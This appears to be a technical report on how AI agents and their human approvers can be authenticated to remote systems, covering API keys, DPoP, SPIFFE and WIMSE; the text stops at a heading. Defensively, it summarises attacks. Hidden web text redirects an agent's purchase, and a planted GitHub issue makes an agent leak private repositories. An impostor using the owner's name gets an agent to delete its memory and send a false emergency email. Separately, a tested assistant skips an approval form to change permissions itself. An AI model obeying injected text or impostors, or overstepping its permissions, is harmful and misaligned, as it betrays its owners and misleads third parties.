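# Cryptographic identity for AI agents and authentication of their human approvers across remote systems

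## What a remote system needs to know about an agent

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions, such as querying a database, sending an email or placing an order, and carries them out through tools. While an agent works only on its owner's computer, its identity is rarely in question, because the computer attributes everything the agent does to the account it runs under. When the agent calls a system that somebody else runs, that system cannot see the owner's computer. It has to decide whether to do what the agent's message asks, using only the message and whatever it can check with parties it already trusts.

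*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online login, describes the central question for any service as whether a particular agent has permission to take a particular action, for a particular person or organisation, at that moment. Security engineers have dealt with versions of this question for decades, first for people logging in and later for programs calling other programs. Not all agent protocols started with a way to answer it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the leading standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, initially had no authentication and gained it only after feedback from users.

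### An order for 400 sensors

Suppose that Ana, an engineer, starts a purchasing agent on her laptop. The agent compares prices and then places a €10,000 order with a supplier's system for 400 sensors at €25 each. At Ana's company, an order of that size needs the consent of Ben, the finance manager. The company is the agent's operator, because it runs the agent through Ana and answers for it. Ben is the approver, the person whose consent the agent needs before it may place the order. The supplier's system is the relying party, the remote system that must accept or refuse the request.

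Before shipping €10,000 worth of sensors, the supplier has reason to ask:

1. Which agent is this?
2. Who operates it?
3. What may it do?
4. Did Ben approve this order?
5. Is all of that still true?

The fifth question is needed because the answers to the others can become out of date. Ben may have changed his mind, Ana may have left the company, or someone may have stolen the laptop. Revocation means withdrawing a credential, grant or approval before it expires, and it only helps if the supplier learns of it in time.

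"Which agent" can mean several things. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the agent proper (a model configured with particular instructions and tools), the workload (one running process on one host) and delegated identity, which rests on what a person or organisation has authorised the software to do. A thousand copies of Ana's agent, started on a thousand laptops with the same model and instructions, would be the same model and the same agent proper but different workloads. The supplier probably cares most about delegated identity, unless something goes wrong and it needs to find out which copy placed the order.

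Four functions of a security system address these questions. Identification attaches a name to a party, in this case labelling the request as coming from a particular purchasing agent at Ana's company. Authentication checks that the label is true. Authorization determines what that party may do. Accountability lets people establish afterwards who did what and on whose authority, ideally with evidence strong enough that nobody involved can plausibly deny their part (non-repudiation).

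Problems start when a system treats a good answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a practitioner describes a test of a company assistant meant to file access requests. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds the agent skipped the request form and tried to change the permissions directly. This was a single test, but it illustrates that a sign-in can establish who is asking without settling what the agent may do about it. Similarly, the supplier could authenticate Ana beyond any doubt and still not know whether she may spend €10,000 or whether Ben agreed.

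Accountability can fail even when everything else works. The FedScoop opinion piece *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that if an agent works through an employee's own credentials, the log may record that the employee's account opened a system, but it will not record whether the employee did it, the agent did it on request, or the agent took a route nobody expected.

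### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

Most attempts to answer the supplier's questions rely on a few cryptographic tools, which people can use correctly without knowing the underlying mathematics.

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the message's hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a hash that looks unrelated, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. If Ana's company and the supplier each hash the order and get the same value, they can be confident that they hold the same order. But a hash alone doesn't show who wrote the message, because computing one requires no secret and anyone who alters the order can compute a new hash to go with it.

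For that the sender needs a key pair, two linked values that a program generates together. The private key stays with its owner. The public key can go to anyone, because with keys of adequate length nobody has a feasible way to work back from it to the private one. To sign a message *m*, the sender's software combines the hash of *m* with the private key:

*signature = Sign(private key, Hash(m))*

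The recipient then runs *Verify(public key, Hash(m), signature)*, which returns yes or no. It returns no if *m* has changed since it was signed or if a different private key made the signature.

A yes means that someone, or some program, with access to that private key signed exactly those bytes. It does not follow that Ana was at the keyboard or that the signer understood the order. Nor does it follow that the signature is recent: an eavesdropper who copied yesterday's signed order could send it again today, and the check would still succeed. The usual defence against such a replay is to make each signed message unique, either by including the time and a number used only once, or by having the recipient send a random challenge for the sender to sign. (Passkeys, with which many people now log in to websites, work by the second method.)

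The supplier may hold a public key and a valid signature without knowing whose key it is. A certificate is a signed document in which an authority states that a public key belongs to a given name until a given date. The supplier checks the authority's signature with the authority's public key, which it must have obtained beforehand, or follows a chain of certificates up to an authority it already trusts. Web browsers do this whenever they open a bank's site. The procedure does not ensure that the authority is careful or honest, and a certificate issued to the wrong party will pass every check until it expires or someone revokes it.

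An agent has a cryptographic agent identity when it can prove who it is with a private key and someone else has vouched that the key belongs to that agent.

### Credentials that work for anyone, and credentials tied to a key

Many services accept a bearer credential, a secret that works for whoever holds it, instead of requiring a signature from the caller. The simplest kind is the API key, a long random string that a service issues to a customer, whose software sends it with every call. An authorization server issues another kind, the access token, often after a user has clicked through a consent page. The token can specify which service it is for, what it permits and when it expires. OAuth 2.0, the dominant standard for access tokens, lets a calendar app read someone's appointments without learning their password. The issuer often signs the token, so a service can detect a forged or altered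 one. But the signature doesn't show who is presenting the token, so anyone who steals an ordinary access token can use it.

*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that agents make this old weakness worse. They carry keys and tokens across many networks and tools, and people leave the same secrets readable in configuration files, notes and logs. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures that put the share of organisations treating agents as independent parties with their own identities at only 21.9%, and the share running them on shared API keys at 45.6%. If ten agents share one key, the supplier cannot tell which of them ordered the sensors, and the company cannot cut off one without cutting off all ten.

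The alternative is proof of possession, a signature showing that the sender holds the private key to which a credential is tied. In Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an extension of OAuth, it works roughly as follows:

- The agent's software generates a key pair and sends the public key to the authorization server when it asks for a token.
- The server ties the token to that key, typically by writing the key's hash into the token.
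- With each request, the software signs a short statement containing the type and address of the call, the time and a one-time identifier.
- The receiving service checks that the token is genuine, that the key matches the hash, and that the signature on the statement is valid and fresh.

With DPoP, someone who copies the token from a log cannot use it without the private key. NIST credits DPoP with mitigating many token thefts, but some remain possible. An intruder who controls Ana's laptop may not need to copy the key, because the agent's own software will sign whatever the intruder asks. The signed statement also omits the contents of the order, so it is not evidence of what Ben agreed to.

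### Identity providers and trust domains

Because companies rarely want every internal system to check passwords and keys, they run an identity provider, a central service that authenticates users or software and issues signed statements about them. OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, calls one such statement an ID token. An ID token describes a person who has logged in, whereas an access token lets software use a service. A merchant, acting as the relying party, can present an ID token to the provider to learn more about the user.

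South recommends that services which agents call leave login and permission decisions to a dedicated server of this kind instead of implementing their own logic, and notes that this works particularly well within a single trust domain. A trust domain is the set of systems that accept the same authority's statements about identity. In Ana's company, the file store, payroll system and purchasing database all accept the identity provider's statements about Ben, including that he is the finance manager.

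The supplier is outside that domain. It did not choose the company's identity provider and has no particular reason to trust what that provider says about Ben. For agents that deal with other organisations, this is the most important gap. South considers the current OAuth framework good for agents that work inside one trust domain while the user is present, but says it may fall short when agents cross domains, act with great autonomy or continue after the user has left. The sensor order crosses domains from the start, and if Ben doesn't answer until after lunch, the agent will also have to wait for him.

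### Authenticated delegation

The most useful short statement of what the supplier needs comes from a conference paper by a group that includes the white paper's lead editor. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define authenticated delegation as handing an AI system a job for which it must use tools, websites or a computer, and doing so in a form that lets third parties check three things:

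- (a) the party they are dealing with is an AI agent;
- (b) it is acting on behalf of a specific human user;
- (c) it has the permissions it needs for specific actions.

Third parties need to know an agent's limits. Ana can instruct her agent to spend no more than €10,000, and her company can block certain websites, but the supplier learns of neither restriction. South and colleagues call such controls one-sided and illustrate the danger with a medical case. A physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as able to do whatever a physician can and opens the full patient record, including a video with a specialist's spoken comments. The agent can process only text, so it produces a diagnosis without using the video, and the physician relies on that diagnosis. If the login had included the agent's limits, the portal could have requested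 that a human review the recording.

They add that when two agents meet, each has to check the other. In their example, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent settle a claim, and an impostor posing as the hospital could submit false claims. Ana's agent likewise needs to know it has reached the real supplier before committing her company's money.

The definition covers the first three of the five questions fairly well, but the fourth less well. Part (b) refers to one specific user, but here the agent acts for Ana, and Ben separately consents to this one order. Ben's approval could be treated as one of the permissions in part (c), but the supplier would then need to see that the permission came from him and covers these 400 sensors. The definition does not address the fifth question, although the same paper criticises browser-based agents that store login cookies because users then have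 little ability to revoke access.

Specialists disagree about how much new machinery this requires. South and colleagues think it need not differ substantially from how a calendar app gets access today, though it calls for more care. Otsuka and colleagues argue that designers must start from first principles, because agents are easy to copy, behave differently on identical inputs and have no legal standing of their own. Their own survey of standards only partly supports this. They rate the existing credentials for running programs as ready for production, and find that authentication is the most mature function, simple delegation is partly covered, and longer chains of delegation are not covered at all. The case for starting afresh therefore looks weak for proving which key signed a request, but much stronger for tracing authority through several agents or predicting anything about what an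 authenticated agent will do next.

### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST has taken the evolutionary side, proposing to apply existing standards to agents. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), in February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. The paper consists largely of questions, including what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how an organisation can grant the least privilege necessary when it cannot fully predict which actions the agent will need. Two others, which are close to the supplier's fourth question, are how to bind an agent's identity to a human's where a person must authorise an action, and how to trace the agent's actions back to that authorisation so that nobody can later deny them.

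The paper limited the first phase to agents inside enterprises, where the organisation has more control over both the agent and the systems it reaches. It left out external agents from untrusted sources. Ana's agent is one of these to the supplier until shown otherwise, so the hardest part of the example fell outside the project's original scope.

Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, described about 650 emailed replies, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. He also said that more respondents wanted to evolve existing standards than to replace them, and that the centre had decided to cover consumer uses too. The August blog post, which drew on the comments, warned against shared credentials, long-lived keys, running agents under local user accounts, and asking people for approval so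 often that they click "allow" without reading. It acknowledged that consumer-facing cases are harder because the business has little or no control over the agent's identity and may struggle to tell an agent from a person.

Ten design tenets followed on 27 October 2026 in Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post written with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Grouped as in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they amount to these requirements:

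- Each agent has an accountable identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People come into the decision when the stakes rise.
- What the agent may do stays separate from what the agent decides to try.
- A record of its actions exists that the agent cannot alter and in which tampering shows.

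NIST intends the tenets to work together, and the "confused deputy" attack shows why. In this attack, someone tricks a program into using its privileges for the wrong party. For example, a web page that Ana's agent reads while comparing prices might contain hidden text telling it to order 4,000 sensors. Delegation limits the agent to the authority Ana gave it, and least privilege keeps that authority small. Policy separation puts the spending limit outside the model, where the hidden text cannot change it. A deterministic access decision gives the same answer to the same request, regardless of how the page influenced the model. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient", where guardrails are the training and filters meant to keep a model from misbehaving.

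NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, and the project aims to close that gap. In September the centre outlined a demonstration in software development and deployment. It plans further demonstrations in enterprise and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide with worked implementations. The centre began this work earlier than usual, as Galluzzo explained: "Normally, standards are in a much more mature place when we start."

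## Why an identity tied to the local operator fails across a network

Ana's purchasing agent runs under her account, reads her files and uses keys she gave it. If it has no other identity, it has an operator-bound local identity, which depends on its operator's account, files or credentials on one machine. Many agents start this way because it is the quickest way to get them working.

### How a computer identifies an agent

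A local identity usually takes one or more of these forms:

- A process under the user's account. When Ana starts the agent, the operating system labels the running program with her user ID, and every program that the agent starts inherits the label.
- A name in a configuration file. OpenClaw, the open-source agent software that Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, used for their experiments, keeps the agent's name, its instructions and a description of its owner in text files. The model receives these files on every turn, and the agent can edit them.
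- An API key in an environment variable, which is a named setting that the operating system hands to a program when it starts.
- A display name in a chat service, such as "Ana" or "Purchasing agent".

On one machine, these can be enough. The operating system attaches the user ID itself, so an ordinary program cannot simply claim another user's, and it checks that ID against a file's permissions whenever the agent opens the file. If the agent needs consent, it asks on the screen, and the approver is whoever sits at the keyboard of a computer that Ana unlocked. If something goes wrong, Ana can end the process. It may not matter much whether she or the agent caused the result, because she answers for it either way.

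Even on the local machine, the operating system authenticates the account, not the agent. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design for agent credentials, notes that most desktop systems cannot prove which process asked for a signature. This weakness is tolerable while everyone who relies on the identity can also see the laptop.

### What reaches the supplier

The supplier cannot see the laptop. The agent's order reaches it as a message requesting 400 sensors, along with an API key the supplier issued to Ana's company. The message may name "purchasing-agent" as the sender and include the words "approved by Ben".

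| Local identity | What supports it at Ana's company | What the supplier can check |
|---|---|---|
| Process under Ana's account | The operating system's user ID | Nothing, because the user ID stays on the laptop |
| Name in a configuration file | Ana, who chose the name | That the message contains the name |
| API key | File and process permissions on the laptop | That the key is valid |
| Chat display name | The chat service's own account records | Nothing, unless it can consult those records |

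The key is the only item on this list that the supplier can test, and a valid key shows only that the sender has a copy of it.

### An agent that looks like Ana

The agent might instead log in to the supplier's portal with Ana's own password, leaving the supplier no sign that an agent is involved. In the August 2026 post from NIST, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo describe people running agents locally and giving them the user's credentials and permissions, which is convenient and suits developers who like to work on their own machines. They write that the agent can then impersonate the user and do nearly everything the user can, including things the user did not fully understand or agree to.

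Fisher and Galluzzo add that local deployment makes it hard to keep a central register of agents. They also warn that an agent trying to finish its task may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access.

A group of identity practitioners went further in the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), calling credential sharing between people and agents the most pressing threat to agent systems. Members reported private equity firms whose AI assistants used a partner's credentials to search email and documents while vetting acquisitions, and insurers whose agents decided claims while logged in as human adjusters. The response names no firms and gives no counts, so it is evidence that credential sharing has reached sensitive work, but not of how common it is. The response also says that monitoring may not help, because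 rate limits and anomaly detection depend on each credential belonging to one actor with fairly steady habits. If an agent shares Ana's account, that condition no longer holds for either of them.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. It found that 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish AI agent activity from human activity, 43% ran agents on shared service accounts, and 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* adds that 36% gave agents a dedicated identity. Respondents could choose several answers, so some organisations presumably use all three arrangements at once. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

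### A copied key works anywhere

An API key lets the supplier treat the company's software differently from its staff, but the file permissions that protect the key on Ana's laptop do not protect copies of it elsewhere.

Agent tools rely heavily on such keys. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a survey for the security vendor Astrix, collected 5,205 GitHub repositories that seemed to contain MCP servers, the programs that give agents access to tools. It used an AI model to classify the credentials mentioned in each README. About 88% of the servers needed credentials, 53% used static API keys or access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. Of the servers with API keys, 79% took them from environment variables.

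These percentages are approximate. Around 30% of the repositories were not real servers, which leaves fewer than 4,000. The AI model also put 26.4% of servers in an "unknown" category, so the true share with static keys could be well above 53%. Developers are not entirely to blame for the static keys. MCP adopted OAuth in March 2025, but Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that many of the services people want to connect do not support OAuth, so tools that connect to them have to use long-term keys.

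In August 2025 attackers published altered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, that searched each computer for credentials and posted them in public GitHub repositories. GitGuardian, a company that sells leak detection, reported 2,349 distinct credentials in *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025). The report's summary says they came from 1,079 developer systems, and Ganesan repeats the figure as 1,079 machines. But the underlying analysis counted 1,079 public repositories that contained at least one secret. The number of machines may be close to that, but GitGuardian did not measure it.

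Half of the stolen credentials still worked when GitGuardian checked them. Attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public, exposing another 82,901 secrets. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by another security company, Wiz, gives a similar account of the two phases. The malware also prompted AI assistants on the victims' computers to find and list sensitive files. It got a list from only 95 of the 366 systems where it tried this, and some assistants explicitly refused. That is encouraging, but the malware could still read environment variables itself because it ran under the same account as the assistants.

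GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a vendor report from March, examined a larger set of stolen data from Shai-Hulud 2, a similar attack in November 2025. It found 33,185 distinct secrets across 6,943 compromised machines, and at least 3,760 of the secrets still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Most of the machines (59%) were build servers rather than personal computers, so a single infection could expose a whole team's credentials.

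The same report found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before. Public commits grew by about 43%, so secrets per commit fell a little. Secrets for AI services rose by 81% to 1,275,105, though part of the increase may be due to the many detectors GitGuardian had added for these services. MCP configuration files contained 24,008 of the secrets, and 2,117 of those still worked, according to GitGuardian's summary of the report.

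Later incidents suggest that the problem persisted through 2026:

- In August, a worm used a software maintainer's stolen publishing credentials to infect other packages that the maintainer could update. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) counted more than 400 affected packages.
- In November, attackers used 4,837 stolen GitHub accounts to plant a program that steals secrets, which ran in at least 1,806 repositories, as reported in The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026). Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) puts the number of repositories that received it, whether or not it ran, in the tens of thousands.
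- Also in November, Microsoft disclosed an intrusion in which an attacker's AI agent searched public GitHub, found a leaked secret and signed in with it as a company's application. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) says that the agent was extracting data five minutes after its search began. When some of its requests failed, it corrected them in about 28 seconds without human help.

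A key can also cause damage without being stolen. Ganesan describes a 2025 case in which researchers planted instructions in a public GitHub issue. An agent that read the issue fetched material from its user's private repositories and published it. The agent used its own legitimate token, which covered every repository the user could reach.

### Two agents with the same name

Names are even weaker proof of identity than keys, because anyone can use a name without stealing anything. Otsuka and colleagues observe that an agent's instructions, persona, tools and credentials can all change, and that none of them is tied to a single agent the way a fingerprint is tied to a person.

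Shapira and colleagues demonstrated what can happen when an agent relies on a name. Twenty researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to break agents that had email accounts, access to a command line and a presence on the chat service Discord. One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris. Another researcher asked Ash for sensitive information about other users, and Ash refused and referred the request to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again:

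- In the same channel, the attempt failed. Discord gives each account a permanent ID, and the agent detected that the ID did not match.
- In a new private channel, the attempt succeeded. The agent had no access to the earlier conversation there and accepted the impostor on the basis of the name and the tone of the messages. It began to carry out a shutdown, deleted the files that held its memory and configuration, and let the impostor rename it and reassign administrative access.

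Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before this attempt worked, so the case proves that the attack is possible but is weak evidence of how often it would succeed. Discord's records were correct throughout, but the agent checked them in one conversation and not in the next. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions. This would help within Discord, but much less when the same agent receives an email or a request from another company's system, where that ID does not identify anyone.

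Software that routes messages between agents can make a similar mistake without any conversation. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, each agent publishes an Agent Card that describes it. The card includes a human-readable name, but A2A does not require the name to be unique. In September 2026, Kumar tested seven open-source implementations for *Agent Name Collision Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). He gave a trusted agent and a less trusted one the same name, then recorded where a request for the trusted agent went.

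Six of the seven sent it to the wrong agent. Some picked the first agent in a list, while others let a later arrival replace an earlier one. The seventh put both agents on a single message route, where the outcome would depend on the operator's configuration. If Ana's agent kept its contacts this way, a newcomer using the supplier's name could receive the sensor order, including whatever the agent had written about prices and budgets.

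Kumar notes that the attacker must already have an agent on the victim's list of contacts, and that in none of the tests did the wrong agent receive credentials that belonged only to the right one. He chose the implementations because they had the flaw, so "six of seven" is not an estimate of how many products are vulnerable. He also examined seven other designs that avoided the problem, for example by rejecting duplicate names or by routing on an identifier that the operator controls. A2A therefore permits the mistake but does not require it. Kumar recommends routing by a stable identity tied to the place where the agent was first enrolled, and using names only for display.

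### Cutting off one agent

Ana can stop the agent on her laptop by ending its process, but the supplier may still accept a copied key or an open login session. To block these, the supplier has to refuse the credential itself, which also locks Ana out if the agent used her account.

In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, the most common way to contain an agent, reported by 49% of organisations, was to disable an identity or revoke a token. This can also cut off a person or another agent that uses it. Another 42% shut down the computing environment where the agent ran, which leaves its credentials valid elsewhere. A third of organisations did not know how often they replaced their agents' credentials.

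People often don't revoke exposed keys. GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. This may be because owners cannot tell what else would stop working if they revoked a key, or because they believe that deleting the file dealt with the leak. Help Net Security describes a controlled test in which GitGuardian planted nine credentials in a simulated repository and set an AI agent to examine it. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of them, including one that, according to the repository's history, someone had removed immediately after adding it.

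### "Approved by Ben"

Ben's consent is the hardest thing to prove to the supplier. At the company, he may have clicked a button or replied to Ana in a chat, and a colleague could look that up or ask him. The supplier gets only the words "approved by Ben". It can check that they arrived with a valid key, but not that Ben is the finance manager, that he saw a total of €10,000, or that he saw anything at all. The message would look the same if Ana had typed the words, or if the agent had added them because of hidden instructions on a web page.

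Shapira and colleagues produced a small version of this after their two weeks had ended. A researcher again posed as Chris, told Ash about an invented emergency in which a named person was threatening others, and instructed it to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its contacts, and some of them asked about the message within minutes. Checking the sender would have reassured them, because the message had come from Ash's account, even though the owner had approved none of it.

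Having the agent ask people more questions does not solve this, and people may stop reading the questions. Fisher and Galluzzo point to elicitation, an MCP feature that lets an agent request more information from its user during a task. It is useful for clarifying instructions, but an agent could also use it to ask for a password, so the MCP specification warns against requesting sensitive information this way. If Ben gave the agent his password, it could log in as him and approve its own orders.

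### Whether sandboxes and vaults are enough

Companies that take security seriously may already run agents in sandboxes and keep their keys in vaults. These measures reduce the harm a compromised agent can do, but they were not designed to let an outsider check who approved an order.

A sandbox is a restricted environment, such as a container or a virtual machine, that limits what a program can reach. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend one for local agents, together with a hardened harness, the software that launches an agent and controls its tools. If Ana's agent ran in a sandbox, malicious instructions could not make it read private files she had kept outside. *Agents of Chaos* also shows the limits of this protection. Every agent in the study ran on its own isolated virtual machine, so the impostor who took over Ash did not gain access to Chris's computer. But the isolation did not help the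 agent recognise Chris, and it did not stop the false warning from going out by email, because the agent was allowed to send email. The supplier cannot see whether an order came from inside a sandbox, and could not verify a note saying that it did.

A vault is a central store that releases secrets to approved programs. Alongside its survey, Astrix published a tool that fetches a key from a vault and starts an MCP server with the key in an environment variable, so nobody has to leave it in a configuration file. Skverer acknowledges that this does not reduce the key's permissions or lifetime, although the owner can have the vault replace it regularly. Some owners seem to use vaults to keep long-lived secrets instead. Members of the OpenID Foundation group had seen companies store agent tokens that stayed valid for four months.

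A key also has to leave the vault before an ordinary program can use it. On 17 November 2026, attackers published two tampered releases of Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), the added code collected environment variables, including those of up to 300 other running programs. A tool like Astrix's puts the key in these variables. The code also tried to request new tokens from cloud services, though researchers had not confirmed that it obtained any. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder argued that a build system able to request tokens "is itself a credential", so replacing the stored keys would not be enough.

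Central stores are also attractive targets. The agent in the Microsoft case got in with a leaked credential and was taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing secrets. In October, The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reported that a master key for LiteLLM, a gateway to AI models, had leaked and nobody had revoked it. Attackers used it to steal GitHub tokens and publish a malicious software release.

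Some companies go further and use a proxy that adds the key to each request after it leaves the agent, so the model never handles the key. Ganesan considers this a partial solution because the secret is still a bearer credential when it reaches the service. A key held in secure hardware would be much harder to copy, but the supplier would have to accept signatures in place of the key. As long as the supplier accepts the key alone, moving it from a text file to a vault or a proxy doesn't change the order the supplier receives, so the supplier learns nothing more about the agent, Ana or Ben.

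## Giving a running agent a key, and what the key identifies

Ana's agent needs its own private key, and someone has to vouch for it, before the supplier can accept signatures instead of an API key. Companies already do this for ordinary programs with workload identity, a short-lived credential that their systems issue to a running program after checking its environment. Nobody has to save a secret in advance where the program, or malware, can read it.

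### How SPIRE issues a key

The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) specifies one such credential. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes SPIRE, a production-ready implementation of the framework with a central server that signs identities and a small service on each machine, or node. SPIRE calls that service an agent, but it involves no AI, so this section calls it the "node service".

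Suppose that Ana's company moves her purchasing agent from the laptop to a cloud server. The agent would get its key like this:

1. An administrator registers the agent. According to SecureW2's *Workload Identity*, the entry contains a SPIFFE ID, the properties a program must have to receive that ID (selectors), and the node service that may request it. The ID combines the company's trust domain with a path, as in `spiffe://company.example/purchasing-agent`.
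2. The machine proves itself. The node service gives the server evidence such as the cloud provider's data about the machine or readings from a security chip. If the evidence is valid, the server issues the node service a credential of its own.
3. The agent's process asks for an identity through a connection that stays inside the machine. It doesn't need a password.
4. The node service checks the process. It can look up which container, system service or user account the process belongs to, as Evertrust explains, and compare the result with the selectors.
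5. The process receives its SPIFFE ID, a private key, a short-lived certificate for that key, and the authority certificates it needs to check other programs.
6. Before the certificate expires, the node service supplies a new one.

When the agent connects to another system, the two can use mutual TLS, a version of the encryption behind secure websites in which both sides present certificates. The agent's software signs data unique to that connection, so an eavesdropper cannot reuse the exchange later. SPIFFE also allows a token in place of the certificate, but an attacker who intercepts the token can reuse it. SPIFFE therefore advises using certificates whenever possible and keeping tokens for cases where certificates are hard to use, such as when a load balancer sits between the agent and the other system.

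How much the certificate proves depends heavily on step 4. If the only selector is a user account, any program running under that account, including malware, can obtain the agent's identity, which would bring back much of the problem on Ana's laptop. A selector that specifies one container is narrower.

Renewal limits the damage from theft. If the certificate lasts an hour, someone who copies it along with its key has at most an hour to use them. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a control system for agents that uses this kind of identity, with credentials that last minutes. The system is running in private pilots, and the paper reports no measured outcomes. One drawback is that every agent needs a helper program running beside it.

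They also warn that a receiving system can easily make the mistake of reading the caller's name from a message header, where an agent framework may have written it, instead of from the certificate. The agent can then choose its own identity, however carefully SPIRE checked the agent.

### What WIMSE and AIMS add for agents

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE). According to API Evangelist's *WIMSE*, the group's charter is deliberately narrow, covering the identity of running software and excluding the identities of people.

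WIMSE defines a certificate compatible with SPIFFE's and a token tied to a key. The IETF draft on credentials requires a program that presents either one to prove that it holds the private key. If a proxy between the agent and the supplier ends one encrypted connection and starts another, the supplier never sees the agent's certificate. In that case, the agent can use the token and sign the individual request.

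The signature covers the type of request, its target, a hash of its content and the identity token. The supplier's check would therefore fail if something along the way changed 400 sensors to 4,000, a change that DPoP would not detect. The supplier would still have no evidence that Ben had approved the order.

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, apply these tools to AI agents. Their draft, whose authors work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, calls its overall model the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). It treats an agent as a workload that repeatedly consults a language model and uses tools until it reaches a stopping condition. The authors deliberately avoid inventing a new protocol. Instead they set rules for combining existing ones:

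- Every agent has exactly one WIMSE identifier, which may be a SPIFFE ID.
- Its credentials tie that identifier to a key and have an expiry time.
- The issuing system assesses the agent and its environment when it first issues a credential and again when it renews one. The draft leaves the method to each organisation.
- The language model never has access to the credentials.
- Audit records include the agent's identifier and the user it acts for, if there is one.

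The rule about the model prevents hostile text from getting the model to reveal a key, but the text could still get the model to request a harmful action, which the surrounding software would then sign.

AIMS is further along than it was in July, but it isn't a standard. The WIMSE group has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, according to the IETF's record for the draft, last updated on 9 September 2026. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change a great deal. In April, Otsuka and colleagues found that important security sections were unwritten. The July version on the IETF (2026) site has a security section, but it is two paragraphs long and mostly refers readers to other specifications.

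The WIMSE documents that AIMS builds on were also unfinished. In July the credentials draft was in last call, the final round of comments within the group, and several authors hoped to finish their drafts before the next IETF meeting. The group's mailing list archive (IETF, 2026) shows members still discussing last-call comments on the request-signing draft in early September.

At the IETF's July meeting, according to the minutes, one participant opposed adopting AIMS at that stage because it conflated definitions. Another did not believe that all agents are workloads, and asked whether something with only a client ID and a secret would count. If Ana used an agent on a platform that gave her only an ID and a secret, her company would have no node service to check the process and would lack most of the assurance that SPIRE provides.

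### Secure chips, enclaves and remote attestation

SPIRE gives the private key to the agent's process, so malware on the same machine may be able to copy it. A secure chip can prevent this by generating the key internally and signing on request without releasing it. Many laptops have such a chip, called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and Apple devices have a Secure Enclave. AIMS encourages using this hardware where available but does not require it.

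The chip does little to control which software can request signatures. A trusted execution environment isolates the running program, as well as the key, from other software on the machine. AMD and Intel processors offer this, as does Amazon's Nitro system in the cloud.

From a signature alone, the supplier cannot tell whether the key is in a chip or a text file. Remote attestation is a way to find out. The attester, which is the machine in question, produces signed evidence about itself, and a verifier evaluates it. A typical exchange has four steps:

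1. The verifier sends a random number, so that the machine cannot reuse old evidence.
2. The hardware signs a report containing that number, the agent's public key and a measurement, which is a hash of the software that the machine loaded.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the hardware manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with the value it expects.
4. If everything matches, the verifier confirms this to the relying party or releases a key to the machine.

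The attestation result is reliable only if the manufacturer has protected its signing keys and the verifier has an accurate list of expected measurements. A match shows that the machine loaded the expected software, which may still have flaws.

Standardising this for workloads has been contentious. At the July WIMSE meeting, Tirumal Reddy proposed attaching evidence to individual requests, because evidence exchanged while setting up an encrypted connection stops at the first proxy. One participant objected that the evidence must be connected to the session and pointed to a known vulnerability. Reddy replied that a unique number ties the evidence to the request. Another participant thought that combining evidence about a platform with evidence about a key was very complex.

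### The Agent Authenticator

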